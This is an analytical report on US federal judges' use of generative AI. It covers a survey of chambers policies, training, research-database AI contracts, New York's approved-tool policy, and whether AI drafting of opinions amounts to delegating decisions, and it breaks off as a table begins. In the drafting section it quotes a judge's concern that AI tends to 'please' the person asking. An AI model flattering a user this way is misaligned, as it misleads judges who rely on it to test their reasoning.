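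Some courts had their own AI policies. One judge in the Northwestern survey allowed the use of AI with disclosure and permission, "consistent with court policy". Other judges said their districts had not yet given them any approved tools. A Law360 article carried by MLex found that approaches across state and federal courts ranged from court systems providing their own AI tools and training to unwritten policies that amounted to "don't ask, don't tell".

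### What judges said their policies were

Jaitley and colleagues asked judges for their policy on how the people in their chambers may use AI. Of the 108 who answered, 7.4% permitted and encouraged it, 25.9% permitted it, 17.6% discouraged it without formally prohibiting it, and 20.4% formally prohibited it. Another 24.1% had no official policy, and the remaining five judges had nobody working in their chambers.

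The table converts the percentages for each type of judge back into counts. Its last row combines the 19 judges who discouraged AI with the five who had no staff.

| Policy | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District | Appeals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Permitted | 8 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 28 |
| Formally prohibited | 2 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 22 |
| No official policy | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 26 |
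| Discouraged, or no staff | 9 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 42 | 6 | 108 |

Only two of the 30 bankruptcy judges (6.7%) had a formal ban on AI, compared with 26.7% of magistrate judges and 26.2% of district judges. At the rate of the other two groups, about eight bankruptcy judges would have had one. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although a few large gaps are likely to appear by chance when this many groups and answers are compared. Despite having fewer bans, bankruptcy judges were slightly less likely than district judges to permit AI, and a third of them had no official policy. Magistrate judges were the most likely to encourage AI and, by a very small margin, also the most likely to ban it.

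Jaitley and colleagues also give a higher figure, 41.7%, for judges without an official policy. They add the 19 judges who discouraged AI to the 26 who said they had no official policy, on the view that discouraging AI without formally prohibiting it is not a policy. But they concede in a footnote that the survey option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous, and that "Prohibited but no formal policy" would have been clearer. Some judges who chose the ambiguous option described uses that they allowed. One let staff use AI only as a research tool and only if they independently verified the sources, which most people would call a policy. Another allowed AI "with special permission".

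The 41.7% figure therefore probably overstates the share of chambers without rules, but it could easily understate the share without written rules, because judges were not asked whether their policies were in writing. One judge who chose "permitted" described nothing more formal than suggesting, in brainstorming sessions, that AI might give a first answer to a question. About a quarter of judges said they had no official policy, which is a simpler and safer figure to quote.

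### The same rule under different names

In their written comments, judges commonly said that clerks could use the AI in Westlaw or Lexis to find cases but could not have AI write for them. Judges with roughly this rule gave different answers to the policy question. One who "permitted" AI let clerks start their research with it in either database but told them that the work they handed in must be their own. Another, who "formally prohibited" AI, let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research and nothing else. A third had "no official policy" and allowed both databases' AI products for research but not for drafting.

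A judge with a more permissive label can be stricter about some uses of AI. One judge who permitted and encouraged AI had a firm policy against letting it generate the content of orders, opinions or communications. That policy is stricter on emails than the practice of a judge with no official policy, whose chambers used AI to draft correspondence unrelated to cases.

Some of the 20.4% of judges who formally prohibited AI still allow it for certain uses. Of the six who explained their bans, three mentioned exceptions, one of them for birthday poems. Another judge had first let clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant from Westlaw's owner. Afterwards the team agreed that the risks of using AI for case research and decisions outweighed the benefits, and the judge banned it for those purposes.

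Practices varied just as widely among judges who reported "no official policy." One barred staff from using AI to draft court documents or conduct legal analysis. Another let anyone use it, in chambers or in lawyers' filings, as long as the arguments had merit and the cases were real. That judge wrote that staff could also search Google or phone a relative, because what mattered was "the result being correct" and not where it came from.

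This last approach needs no definition of AI and no revision when Westlaw adds a feature. But it relies on somebody noticing when the result is wrong. A judge who had carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time worried that a weak researcher, or one who wanted the easy way out, would skip the precautions. In a chambers that busy, a rule about results may have little effect until after a mistake has left chambers.

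Jaitley and colleagues conclude from the comments that many judges weigh particular uses of AI instead of simply allowing or forbidding it. That seems right, but only 40 judges commented on this question, and those with exceptions to explain had more reason to do so. Some of the judges who did not comment may have simply allowed or forbidden AI.

### Rules in particular chambers

A few judges have described their rules publicly. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in San Diego, set out hers in the one-page *Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (Goddard, 2025). The page is dated August 12, 2025, 12 days after the interim guidance went to the courts. Goddard trains other judges on AI and helped write the 2025 guidelines for judges that Judge Xavier Rodriguez co-authored. Despite their title, her chambers guidelines are mandatory for her law clerks and externs, the law students who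 work in her chambers.

Staff may use only generative AI tools that Goddard has approved. When they give her work prepared with one, they must tell her so and be ready to explain how they used it. Without her express permission, they may not upload anything that is sealed or subject to a sealing request, or anything containing personal identifying information such as a Social Security number or a victim's name. Before submitting any draft order, they must run it through a citation checker, such as Westlaw Quick Check, to confirm that it cites no hallucinated authorities. Because this rule covers every draft order, it could also catch an invented case from someone who had not disclosed using AI.

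The page lists no permitted or forbidden tasks and sets no penalties. Goddard controls AI through the choice of tools and a conversation about each use, whereas the interim guidance suggests task lists. This method suits a judge who uses AI for work ranging from routine jobs to first drafts of orders, as Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported. It would be hard to apply across a whole court, where no one person could hear about every use.

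Rodriguez, who sits in San Antonio, encourages his staff to use AI but has three rules for them, according to Bloomberg Government's article. Staff must clear any new AI tool with him, run AI work product through the editing features in Microsoft Word, and check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell in Colorado does not allow AI to evaluate evidence, draft judicial opinions or recommend outcomes in her chambers, she explained in *Judges On AI* (2026). She also prohibits uploading confidential or sensitive information to open systems. Her protocols include keeping separate accounts for work and personal use and removing identifying details from prompts, according to Butler in *Reimagining justice*. For procedural questions, she built a project containing her district's local rules, the federal civil rules and standing orders. She instructed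 the AI to answer only from a rule, always cite that rule, and say when it had no answer.

Dominguez Braswell trains her staff to tell high-risk uses from low-risk ones. She considers AI riskiest in areas she knows little about, because she is less likely to notice a mistake there. At least three judges in the survey took nearly the opposite approach and described AI as a way to start learning about unfamiliar subjects. The two views are compatible if a clerk treats the AI's answer as a lead and then does ordinary research, as one of those three specified. Dominguez Braswell does something similar when she asks AI for a technical primer before an expert testifies, and the testimony then gives her a chance to correct any errors in the primer.

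### Limits or a ban

Dominguez Braswell argues that banning AI is much riskier than allowing limited use. People in many industries began using AI before their employers had a policy on it, and she assumes some would keep using it under a ban. Allowing limited use lets her team discuss AI openly and catch one another's mistakes. The survey offers some indirect support, since several judges did not know whether their staff used AI. But nobody has compared error rates in chambers with and without bans.

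The problem is greater with interns and externs. Goddard told Bloomberg Government that many externs learned to write with generative AI and "may come into your chambers thinking that's fine". Austen Parrish, president of the Association of American Law Schools, said that more schools were letting employers decide whether externs could use AI. If the judge has no policy either, students are left to decide for themselves.

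Some judges still prefer a ban. Judge Julien Neals adopted a written ban on generative AI in research and drafting after the errors in his court. In June 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut told lawyers that law clerks could not use generative AI for anything involving legal research and that interns could not use it at all (Steele, 2026, *'Read The Cases'*). It is unclear whether the Connecticut rules were in place in April. They forbid a use that many other judges allow, and the stricter rule for interns makes sense because judges have little time to get to know them.

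Another argument for a ban is that people who let AI research and analyze the law may lose the ability to do it themselves. Several judges in the survey had this worry, and one wrote that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep their critical thinking sharp. Dominguez Braswell's case for limited use doesn't fully answer this concern. She forms her own view of a case before she turns to AI, but a new clerk with less experience may have no view to start from. A judge who sees the job partly as training could reasonably ban AI research even if the tools become very accurate.

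Chambers policies can spread without the AO's help. The American Law Institute (2025) and Duke Law School's judicial institute offered a webinar on generative AI in chambers that November and made Goddard's guidelines available to download. Another judge could adopt them with few changes beyond the name at the top.

### Orders to lawyers are separate

A chambers policy does not apply to lawyers, and it can be stricter or looser than the same judge's rules for them. Rules for lawyers can also differ between judges of the same court, as they do in the District of Colorado. Wang (2025), in *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings*, required every filing from December 1, 2025 to include a certification about whether the filer had used generative AI to draft it. Six weeks later, Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Between hype and fear*, explained that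 she had issued no standing order on AI because mandatory or restrictive orders could have unintended consequences. The district has an AI committee, which she co-chairs, but lawyers there still have to check what each judge requires.

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana state appeals judge, gave Axios a reason for judges to be more careful with AI than lawyers are: "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law." An opposing lawyer or the judge may catch a mistake in a brief before it affects anyone, but an order takes effect unless a court corrects it.

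### Whether the judiciary had standards

Rodriguez's complaint that "there are no standards right now" seems to contradict the existence of the interim guidance. In the same Law360 interview, he said that federal judges were working "on an ad hoc basis" and that "nothing has been developed". The article is undated, but it mentions that he helped found the Judicial AI Consortium in January, and Law360's June 2026 article dates the founding to the beginning of that year. He therefore spoke at least five months after the guidance went to every federal judge.

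He was right if a standard means a requirement that a judge can fail to meet. The AO described its guidance as suggestions, and the advice it summarized for the Senate would not settle many everyday questions. For example, if a clerk wants to use CoCounsel to look for cases, the AO advises verifying the results, but the judge decides whether the clerk may use the tool at all. Rodriguez's staff could do this once he had approved the product, while the Connecticut judge's clerks could not.

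Much of his complaint also concerned practical problems that a document of general advice could not fix. He pointed to the 94 districts' separate IT departments, and later told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms and training judges to use them.

But Rodriguez also said in the earlier interview that "no one's providing us any guidance", which was wrong if he meant it literally. He may have meant hands-on advice, because he was explaining why judges had started asking one another for help. The consortium admits only judges and holds an open forum roughly every quarter. It had 325 members at the time of the interview and about 350 by June. These totals include state judges, so they don't show how many federal judges had joined.

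### Training

In the Northwestern survey, 42 of 108 judges (38.9%) said their court administration had provided training on AI tools, and 31 of those 42 had attended. Another 49 judges said it had provided none, and 17 were not sure.

Magistrate judges were the most likely to have attended training, at 40.0%, followed by bankruptcy judges at 36.7%. Only 16.7% of district judges had attended. This may be partly because they did not notice or remember invitations, since 23.8% were unsure whether anyone had offered training. But five of the 12 district judges who remembered an offer had not gone.

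Jaitley and colleagues see unmet demand in these numbers, and several judges asked for training in their comments. The high attendance supports that view, although courts may have been more likely to arrange sessions where judges had shown an interest. The question also covered only training from court administration. A judge could truthfully have answered no after learning about AI at a law school event, through the consortium, or in the National Center for State Courts' online course, which is free for federal judges and which Rodriguez recommends to beginners. The 61.1% who reported no training or were unsure are therefore not all untrained.

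It is also unclear whether training makes judges more permissive. Magistrate judges had the highest attendance, but they were slightly more likely than any other large group to ban AI. The published results do not compare the policies of judges who attended with those of judges who didn't. At least one judge with strict restrictions was open to trying AI if the staff were trained to use it judiciously.

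## Legal research: which AI tools judges were allowed to use

Legal research was the most common use of AI in the Northwestern survey, and many judges who restricted AI still let clerks use it inside Westlaw or Lexis. Those judges treated the databases' AI features as already available, but in March 2026 a committee of the Judicial Conference was still considering whether to turn them on.

Four decisions affect whether a clerk may use such a product. The AO decides whether to sign a contract with the company. The judiciary decides whether to turn on the AI features, since it can use the rest of the database without them. A court may limit which tools its staff use, and the judge can allow or forbid a tool in chambers. Judges who wrote about "approved" AI tools in the survey did not explain which of these decisions they meant, so two judges with the same access could disagree about whether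 a tool was approved.

### What a clerk may type or upload

The interim guidance covers procurement, confidentiality and data security, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts did not say in its letter what the guidance recommends on these topics.

Guidance on AI tools has to cover what people put into a tool as well as which tool they choose. Suppose a clerk asks the free version of ChatGPT when a court can reopen a final judgment. The question contains no information about a case, and the main risk is a wrong answer, which the clerk can catch by reading the rule and the decisions under it. But suppose the clerk uploads a sealed motion describing how a defendant helped prosecutors and asks for a summary. Even if the clerk checks the summary and finds no errors, a company that has no agreement with the court now has a copy of the motion.

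According to the Judicial Conference of the United States, the committee considering AI research tools was also working to protect information about cooperating defendants in court filings, and the Federal Judicial Center planned to repeat a 2016 study of harm to people who cooperate.

Martin points out that a user can change a chatbot's settings to stop the company from training its models on what the user types, but the company may still keep the material to personalize the account or let staff review it for abuse. The company can also change its terms later. Martin therefore wants the judiciary to negotiate enforceable contracts under which AI companies retain nothing.

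Even general questions can reveal something if a judge asks enough of them. Martin imagines an AI company that is a party to a lawsuit and can see the questions the judge has asked its chatbot. There is no evidence that this has happened, but AI companies are now in court often enough that it is reasonable to plan for it.

Whether to restrict uploads of public filings is a harder question, because anyone can already read them. Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Wu that when a party asks him to decide a case without a trial, he would begin by "uploading everything", which can include volumes of deposition transcripts. He might then ask the AI to find statements that appear discriminatory. Wu does not name the tool, and the risk depends heavily on whether it is a personal chatbot account or a system under contract to the court. One judge in the survey allowed staff to summarize long documents only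 within Westlaw or Lexis, to avoid spreading court documents to the general public.

That precaution is sensible, but uploading a document to a familiar brand's tool is not automatically safe. LexisNexis states that it purges or retains uploaded documents "as dictated by the customer". For federal courts the customer is the judiciary, so the safety of a clerk's upload depends on terms that the Administrative Office of the US Courts negotiated and the public has not seen.

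### The research contracts

The judiciary's caution about those terms goes back to at least 2023. In *TR Win*, an undated news item for employees of Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, Vital announced that the federal courts were moving to a newer version of the database, Westlaw Precision, "without generative AI". The item probably dates from late 2023, since it describes the company's AI research feature as newly launched and says the company hoped to move the courts onto it in early 2024. Vital reported 26,000 active users across 108 courts. Court officials had seen demonstrations of the AI and were interested in the long run, but wanted to understand its terms and conditions first.

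On November 22 of the following year, the other major database company, LexisNexis (2024), announced a seven-year contract to supply every federal judge, their support staff and other judiciary employees. The contract gave the judiciary "the ability to enable access to Lexis+ AI", which does not mean that they had access. The announcement also described the federal courts as "leading the way" with new legal technology. The version on the company's website omits that claim and makes the sentence about enabling access more general, but still mentions Lexis+ AI in a line below the headline.

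Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel to be provided* (2025) announced a similar arrangement on April 9, 2025. Its multi-year contract with the AO "provides options" for more than 25,000 legal professionals to use Westlaw with the company's AI assistant, CoCounsel, and to use CoCounsel on its own. The contract covers the Supreme Court, the circuit, district and bankruptcy courts, and federal public defenders. The company did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear what the options would cost or whether a single court could adopt them on its own.

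Some readers mistook the options for a completed purchase. Legal IT Insider's *Thomson Reuters signs multi-year contract to provide US Federal Courts with access* reported that the courts "will now be using TR's generative AI offerings". The publication's belated report on the older LexisNexis deal, *ICYMI*, said that the judiciary "now has access to both of these competing GenAI systems". Neither company had announced that. A judge who followed the trade press in 2025 could easily have concluded that the AI in both databases was officially available.

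The companies had good reason to publicize these deals before anyone had turned on the AI. According to Vital, a Thomson Reuters manager told colleagues that what the federal courts say or use "is followed by the masses". A head of knowledge at a law firm or company told Legal IT Insider that such contracts tend to pressure lawyers who appear in those courts to have the same software.

### The committee record of March 2026

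The decision was still open on March 10, 2026, according to the record of that day's session. The AO's director had asked the Committee on Court Administration and Case Management to consider "whether to enable" generative AI in the judiciary's legal research products. The committee had begun consulting five other committees, responsible for the budget, codes of conduct, defender services, information technology and the judicial branch, and would decide after hearing more from them. By then, more than 15 months had passed since the LexisNexis announcement and 11 since the Thomson Reuters announcement.

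The Budget Committee had discussed the long-term cost of enabling AI tools in the research contracts "judiciary-wide". The record gives no figures for that cost, but it shows that money was tight. Funding shortfalls had delayed payments to court-appointed defense lawyers by four months, and many had resigned or stopped taking new appointments. The courts may also find an AI feature hard to give up once thousands of clerks depend on it, which would strengthen the companies' position when the contracts come up for renewal and could by itself justify some delay.

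The record does not show what the ethics committee or the others were expected to contribute. It also omits the 2025 survey and the number of judges already using the products. According to the record, the judiciary was still deciding whether to start using them, though a large minority of its judges said they had already done so.

Some judges were already using AI for research. Two days after the session, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported on a conference talk by Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida. He called himself "a little bit of a power user" and said he had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up.

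### What judges said they used

The table shows how many of the 112 judges in the survey used each product for work. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Jaitley and colleagues published. Judges could report several products, so the rows add up to more than the number of judges who used AI.

| Product | At least weekly | Monthly | Rarely | All users | Share of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
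| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | 15 | 13 | 15 | 43 | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 8 | 19 | 32 | 28.6% |
| CoCounsel | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 | 20.5% |
| Copilot | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 | 15.2% |
| Gemini | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 15.2% |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8.0% |
| Grok | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Perplexity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Vincent AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9% |

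No judge had used Harvey or Legora, two AI products for lawyers. (By coincidence, the share who had used Westlaw's AI is the same as the share who had used none of the 12 products. Both are 43 judges out of 112.)

Judges also used Westlaw's AI more regularly than any other product. All six judges who used any AI daily used Westlaw's AI daily. Of the 23 judges who had tried CoCounsel, 17 used it at least monthly, compared with 13 of the 32 ChatGPT users. This suggests that judges had continuing access to CoCounsel rather than a single demonstration.

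In written comments, four judges described limits on access to AI tools. One wrote that the approved tools were "basically nil". Another wanted to use AI on Lexis or Westlaw, which the judge trusted to find real cases, "but that is not yet allowed". A third had no access to AI through the district's administrators, and a fourth was the only person in chambers with "official access".

The judge who called the approved tools "basically nil" then wrote, "I personally use available tools through Westlaw." The two statements are compatible because, for that judge at least, a tool could be available without being approved.

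### How both could be true

A pilot program is the best-supported explanation. One judge wrote that the district had not yet received any approved AI tools because they "remain for use by certain judges or districts based on a pilot program evaluation". Another reported waiting for several federal judges to finish beta testing generative AI. In FedScoop's *U.S. court system eyeing AI use cases for access to justice* (2025), the AO's AI pilot lead, Paul Drutz-Hannahs, described working with individual courts to find out what AI could do for them, such as chatbots that answer the public's questions after hours. He did not mention a pilot of legal research tools, so the evidence for one comes mainly from the judges.

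A pilot would also help explain the Budget Committee's phrase "judiciary-wide". If some judges already had the AI features, the open question in March 2026 may have been whether to pay for everyone else. This is an inference, because the committees' record does not mention an existing pilot.

The pilot alone may not explain how many judges had used Westlaw's AI, because it would have had to be very large. Allowing for sampling error, the survey puts the share at roughly 30% to 47%, or about 500 to 800 of the 1,738 judges. The true number could be lower if judges in the pilot were more likely to answer a survey about AI, which seems plausible.

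There is also direct evidence of company trials, though less of it. One judge let clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel and then banned AI for case research and decisions. That trial may have been part of the judiciary's own pilot or a separate offer from Thomson Reuters. Trials of Thomson Reuters products could explain part of the gap between Westlaw's 43 users and Lexis's nine, but so could a preference for Westlaw.

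Some judges probably also counted older software as AI. One listed WestCheck, a program for verifying citations, among other uses of AI. Another reported that chambers "just use the Lexis tool to formulate queries". The survey did not define AI, so a judge who knew that Westlaw's search had become more sophisticated might have selected "Westlaw AI-Assisted" without using the generative feature. Such answers could have inflated the Westlaw figure by an unknown amount. This confusion is a weaker explanation for the CoCounsel figure, because CoCounsel has its own name and at least two judges discussed it as something their clerks had used or could use.

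Neither research contract covers ChatGPT, so the obvious explanation is that judges used personal accounts. Martin lists such accounts as one of the three choices judges had in 2026, along with avoiding advanced AI and relying on the products in research databases. Anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser without the judiciary enabling it. But not all of the 32 users were doing legal research, as one had used it to outline a course for lawyers and never for a case. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Law360, in an article carried by MLex, that she believed the judges still exploring public tools such as ChatGPT were a shrinking minority, but she gave no figures.

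The evidence is weakest for local purchases. Forrest described "incredibly high variability" in the tools available to judges and said that many courts lacked money for vetted products. Rodriguez was working toward a generative AI tool for his own district that other federal courts might eventually adopt. But no judge in the survey mentioned a court buying Westlaw's AI or CoCounsel for itself. A court might instead have used an option in the national contract, if the terms allowed that.

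The most likely explanation combines several of these. Some judges had the research tools through a pilot or trial, others used public chatbots on their own, and an unknown number described ordinary database features as AI. Judges outside the pilot correctly reported that nobody had given them anything. A survey question about how users got access could have settled much of this.

A judge who wanted AI that could find real cases, but believed the rules forbade it, could still have used a free chatbot, which is more likely to invent cases. Waiting to enable the research products may have saved money and avoided a premature commitment, but it did not stop judges from using AI for research and may have pushed a few toward worse tools.

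### New York's list

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in October of that year and applies to all of the system's judges and employees. They may use only the generative AI products on an attached list, whether they are working on a court computer or their own. The court system's technology division chooses the products, and everyone must complete a training course before using any of them.

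The list was short. It included Microsoft's Azure AI services and Copilot Chat, which ran inside the court system's private Microsoft environment, and the free version of ChatGPT, which ran outside it. It also included a coding assistant for developers, a translation program, and a fuller version of Copilot that was not yet available.

The policy bars the clerk from giving ChatGPT the sealed motion, because users may not put confidential information into a tool outside the court system's control. It also bars them from uploading any filed document to such a tool, even a public one, because a court might seal the record later or someone may have failed to remove sensitive details. Asking ChatGPT the general legal question breaks none of the mandatory rules, but the policy warns that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research because it may invent citations and analysis.

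New York also defines approval narrowly, as certification that a product is technologically safe to use. A judge or supervisor can still forbid the product for a particular task. This definition avoids some of the confusion in the federal comments, where "approved" could refer to a contract, a pilot or a judge's permission.

Still, New York's list leaves it unclear whether people may use the generative AI in legal research databases. The list includes no Westlaw or Lexis product, so read literally, it bars the use of their generative AI. But the policy also requires users to verify content from the AI features in "established legal research platforms", which suggests that its drafters expected people to use those features. The drafters may have considered them part of databases the courts already had.

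If New York's rule had applied to the federal judges surveyed, those who used Gemini, Grok, Perplexity or Claude would have had to stop. Those who used ChatGPT could have continued with the free version after training, as long as they kept case documents out of it. The rule would be difficult to enforce in some cases, such as when a judge glances at the Gemini answer above Google search results and so uses an unlisted product without choosing to.

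New York can impose such a list because it has a single court administration. *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) announced one policy for the whole system. The AO has no comparable power over how federal judges work, but it could publish an optional list of tools it has vetted and explain which documents are safe to put in each. That would respect judges' independence and still answer the question that several of them raised in the survey.

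New Jersey's state courts built their own tool for searching and querying internal documents, which runs on a commercial language model inside the courts' protected systems. The number of users grew from 11 in the early 2025 pilot to more than 2,000, according to Law360's article on MLex. Los Angeles County's trial court announced a one-year pilot with the start-up Learned Hand in March 2026 and limited it to certain civil motions, Wu reported. Lawyers there could learn which company was involved and what sort of case the pilot covered, while little is public about the federal pilot beyond a few judges' anonymous remarks.

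### Whether the database tools are the right ones

Enabling AI in Westlaw and Lexis would be the easiest choice for the judiciary, since it already has the contracts and judges know the products. Martin argues that relying only on them would be "a fatal mistake" because the most advanced general-purpose models are better at complex research. In one test, Westlaw's tool for surveying laws invented 121 statutory provisions and found less than half as many federal crimes as Gemini Deep Research did. In another, from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 gave a substantially better answer than Westlaw for at least seven of ten states' open-meetings laws. For Pennsylvania, Westlaw's tool analyzed a municipal pension law instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee, which has an open-meetings law.

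These results are a strong reason to compare products before buying them for the whole judiciary. They are weaker evidence about everyday work in chambers, because collecting every relevant statute from a large code differs from finding a few leading cases on a procedural question. The tests also come partly from the article's own authors, although LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had declined to take part in other product comparisons.

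The testing environment that Martin proposes instead could start with public records only. Stanford University has a similar system for nearly 40,000 students and staff. It pays tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models, plus the cost of one or two full-time engineers and some other help. A federal version would probably need stricter security and more support, but Stanford's spending suggests that the judiciary has affordable options besides the two database companies. The companies' prices for their AI features are not public, so the costs cannot be compared.

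The Committee on Court Administration and Case Management does not appear to have announced a decision on the research products by early December 2026. InternetUA reported what Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the AI Task Force, said after the Conference's September session, but mentioned no such decision. Whatever the national decision, each judge would still decide whether clerks could use the products.

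## Drafting and deciding: what could not be delegated to AI

The main limit on AI use in the interim guidance, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO) summarized it, is a caution against delegating core judicial functions such as decision-making and adjudicating cases.

The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions to AI but does not ban it. Judge Robert Conrad's letter to the Senate does not mention drafting, so it is unclear whether writing an opinion counts as a core function. The letter does remind judges that they are accountable for all work done with AI's help, so the AI Task Force evidently expected AI to be used for some work. That work could include opinions or be limited to emails.

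Delegating a decision ordinarily means letting someone else make it. A judge does that by signing whatever the AI recommends, but not by asking it to fix the commas in a finished opinion. Most of the difficulty is in cases between these two, where AI supplies some of the words or ideas and the judge keeps the final say.

Conrad's summary also recommends "extreme caution especially if using AI to aid in addressing novel legal questions". The wording implies that some judges will use AI on such questions, and it does not tell them to stop. He gave no reason for the added caution, but AI's answers to novel questions are harder to check. A clerk can check an AI's answer about an appeal deadline against a rule, but there is no settled answer to check against when no court has decided whether an old statute covers a new kind of contract. The AI's conclusion may be bad even if every case it cites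 is real and accurately summarized. If a judge adopts it, other judges may follow, because the first decision on a question tends to attract attention.

The advice is hard to apply when a judge does not know that a question is novel. An AI answer can state a doubtful rule as if it were settled, so the judge may first need to do ordinary research to find out whether extreme caution is necessary.

### Whether drafting is part of deciding

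Some judges treat writing as part of deciding. One judge let clerks use AI for research but told Jaitley and colleagues that chambers wrote the opinions and did not allow AI "to reason or write for us".

One argument for such a rule is that writing tests a conclusion. Suppose a judge plans to dismiss an age discrimination suit before trial, believing that a manager's remark about wanting "fresh faces" proves nothing. The judge must explain in writing why no reasonable jury could hold the remark against the employer, but every draft is unconvincing. Judges say that such an opinion "won't write", and sometimes they change their minds. A language model could have produced a fluent paragraph in seconds, and the judge might never have learned that the argument was weak.

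A finished draft also influences whoever revises it. It settles which facts come first, which precedent frames the question and which arguments get only a footnote. People who see an answer early tend to stay close to it even when they are free to reject it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A judge may correct everything in a draft without noticing that it left out an argument. One judge in the survey already worried about glossing over "some nuance" when editing employees' work, and believed that AI multiplied the risk.

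The usual reply is that judges have long worked from other people's drafts. A clerk writes a first version, the judge revises and signs it, and the decision is still the judge's. On this view, the same review should be enough when software writes the draft. Drafting help could even improve judging. In *Judges On AI: Examining Administrative, Organizational Uses*, a Law360 article, the Texas district judge Alan Albright described how AI could help with administrative work and organize materials for hearings and opinions, which would give judges more time for contested issues.

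The value of writing is not a sufficient argument against AI drafting, because it would also count against clerks' drafts. The argument is also weak for documents that contain no reasoning to test. The claim about anchoring is plausible but needs evidence from judges, which an experiment could provide by comparing rulings by judges who started from an AI draft, a clerk's draft or a blank page.

But the comparison with clerks has a serious weakness. A clerk who drafts an opinion has usually read the filings and worked through the argument, and can tell the judge that the planned result does not hold up. If the clerk has AI write the draft, perhaps nobody in chambers has tested the reasoning by writing it out. The clerk could ask the AI for objections, but another judge in the survey noted that it tends to "please" the person asking. Review is also easy to skip under pressure, as it was with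 the error-ridden orders of 2025.

Drafting the legal analysis is therefore close enough to deciding that a judge should be warier of using AI for it than for other drafting. The AO's caution, at least in Conrad's summary, does not go that far. A judge who carefully rewrites an AI draft has not delegated the decision in the ordinary sense.

### Judges who draft with AI

Judge Xavier Rodriguez decides first and has AI draft only in areas of law he knows well, which partly answers the objection. The draft cannot influence his choice of outcome because he has already made it, and his knowledge helps him spot a wrong statement of law. He told Wu that AI was "just an extra set of eyes" and that he did his own preparation.

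However, deciding first does not preserve the test that writing provides, because a model asked to justify a ruling will usually do so whichever way the ruling goes. AI may also have affected the judge's view before he decided, since he sometimes asks it before a hearing to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. A judge who did this for only one side would arrive with doubts mostly about that side.

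Two state judges gave Wu similar accounts. Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, both use AI to help draft rulings, and both said it does not decide how they rule. They compared an AI draft to the templates courts use for routine orders. Patterson said he could add relevant facts, case law and findings to a draft, which always took less time than starting from scratch.

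An AI draft is comparable to a template when the order grants an unopposed extension. But a template for a contested ruling leaves the reasoning blank, while an AI draft fills it in. A judge who adds findings to a draft that already has a conclusion also risks choosing them to fit that conclusion. Patterson may have had only simple orders in mind, and he has told his staff not to let the tool's judgment replace their own.

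One judge in the survey, who was very concerned about AI, suggested using it to propose other legal conclusions "after Chambers has arrived at an answer". This takes longer than having AI write up the result, but it gives the judge a reason to reconsider and keeps the writing in chambers.

### The Sedona guidelines

When the interim guidance went out, judges already had more specific, task-by-task advice in the guidelines that Dixon and colleagues published in February 2025. These appeared in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research organization, and lawyers often call them the Sedona guidelines. Of the five judges who wrote them with Maura Grossman, only Rodriguez and Allison Goddard are federal. The others are from courts in Louisiana, Arizona and the District of Columbia.

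The guidelines have no official force. The six who wrote them belonged to a working group of an American Bar Association task force, but they state that the guidelines reflect only their own consensus, not the views of the association or the Sedona Conference. In March 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *AI & the Law* (2025), a newsletter for the federal courts, ran a story about them. The story helped judges find the guidelines but did not make them the Office's policy.

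Provided that a person verifies the output, the guidelines say judges and their staff may use AI to:

- conduct legal research, if the tool's training included a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities
- search and summarize depositions, exhibits and the parties' filings
- create timelines of relevant events
- check whether filings misstate the law or omit relevant authority
- help draft routine administrative orders
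- generate standard court notices and communications
- edit and proofread draft opinions
- make unofficial transcripts and translations
- manage calendars and documents
- study workloads, court data and administrative procedures
- make courts more accessible, including for people without lawyers

The guidelines list editing an opinion as a use of AI, but not drafting one. The omission looks deliberate, because the guidelines limit AI drafting to "routine administrative orders" and standard notices. But they are explicitly not exhaustive, so leaving a task out does not forbid it. Rodriguez's use of AI to draft rulings goes beyond anything on the list he helped write.

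The guidelines are more specific than the AO's advice and also explain why judges should keep the decision. They state that generative AI does not exercise judgment or discretion, which are central to judging. They urge great caution with tools that help determine pretrial release or the consequences of a conviction. They also raise a fairness problem that Conrad's letter does not mention: a judge who gets information or analysis from AI may rely on something the parties never had a chance to answer. The AO went further on novel questions, which the guidelines do not warn about separately.

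The guidelines treat anchoring and "automation bias" as the same danger, but they need different remedies. Automation bias means trusting a machine's answer without checking it, so the remedy is to check, but a judge can remain anchored to an AI draft even after checking it thoroughly. For example, a judge can confirm that all 12 cases in the draft are real and accurately described, and still accept its choice of which cases mattered.

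### From a speech to a ruling

The table applies the AO's caution to seven tasks, roughly in order of how much they could affect a ruling. The last column is an interpretation, because Conrad gave no worked examples.

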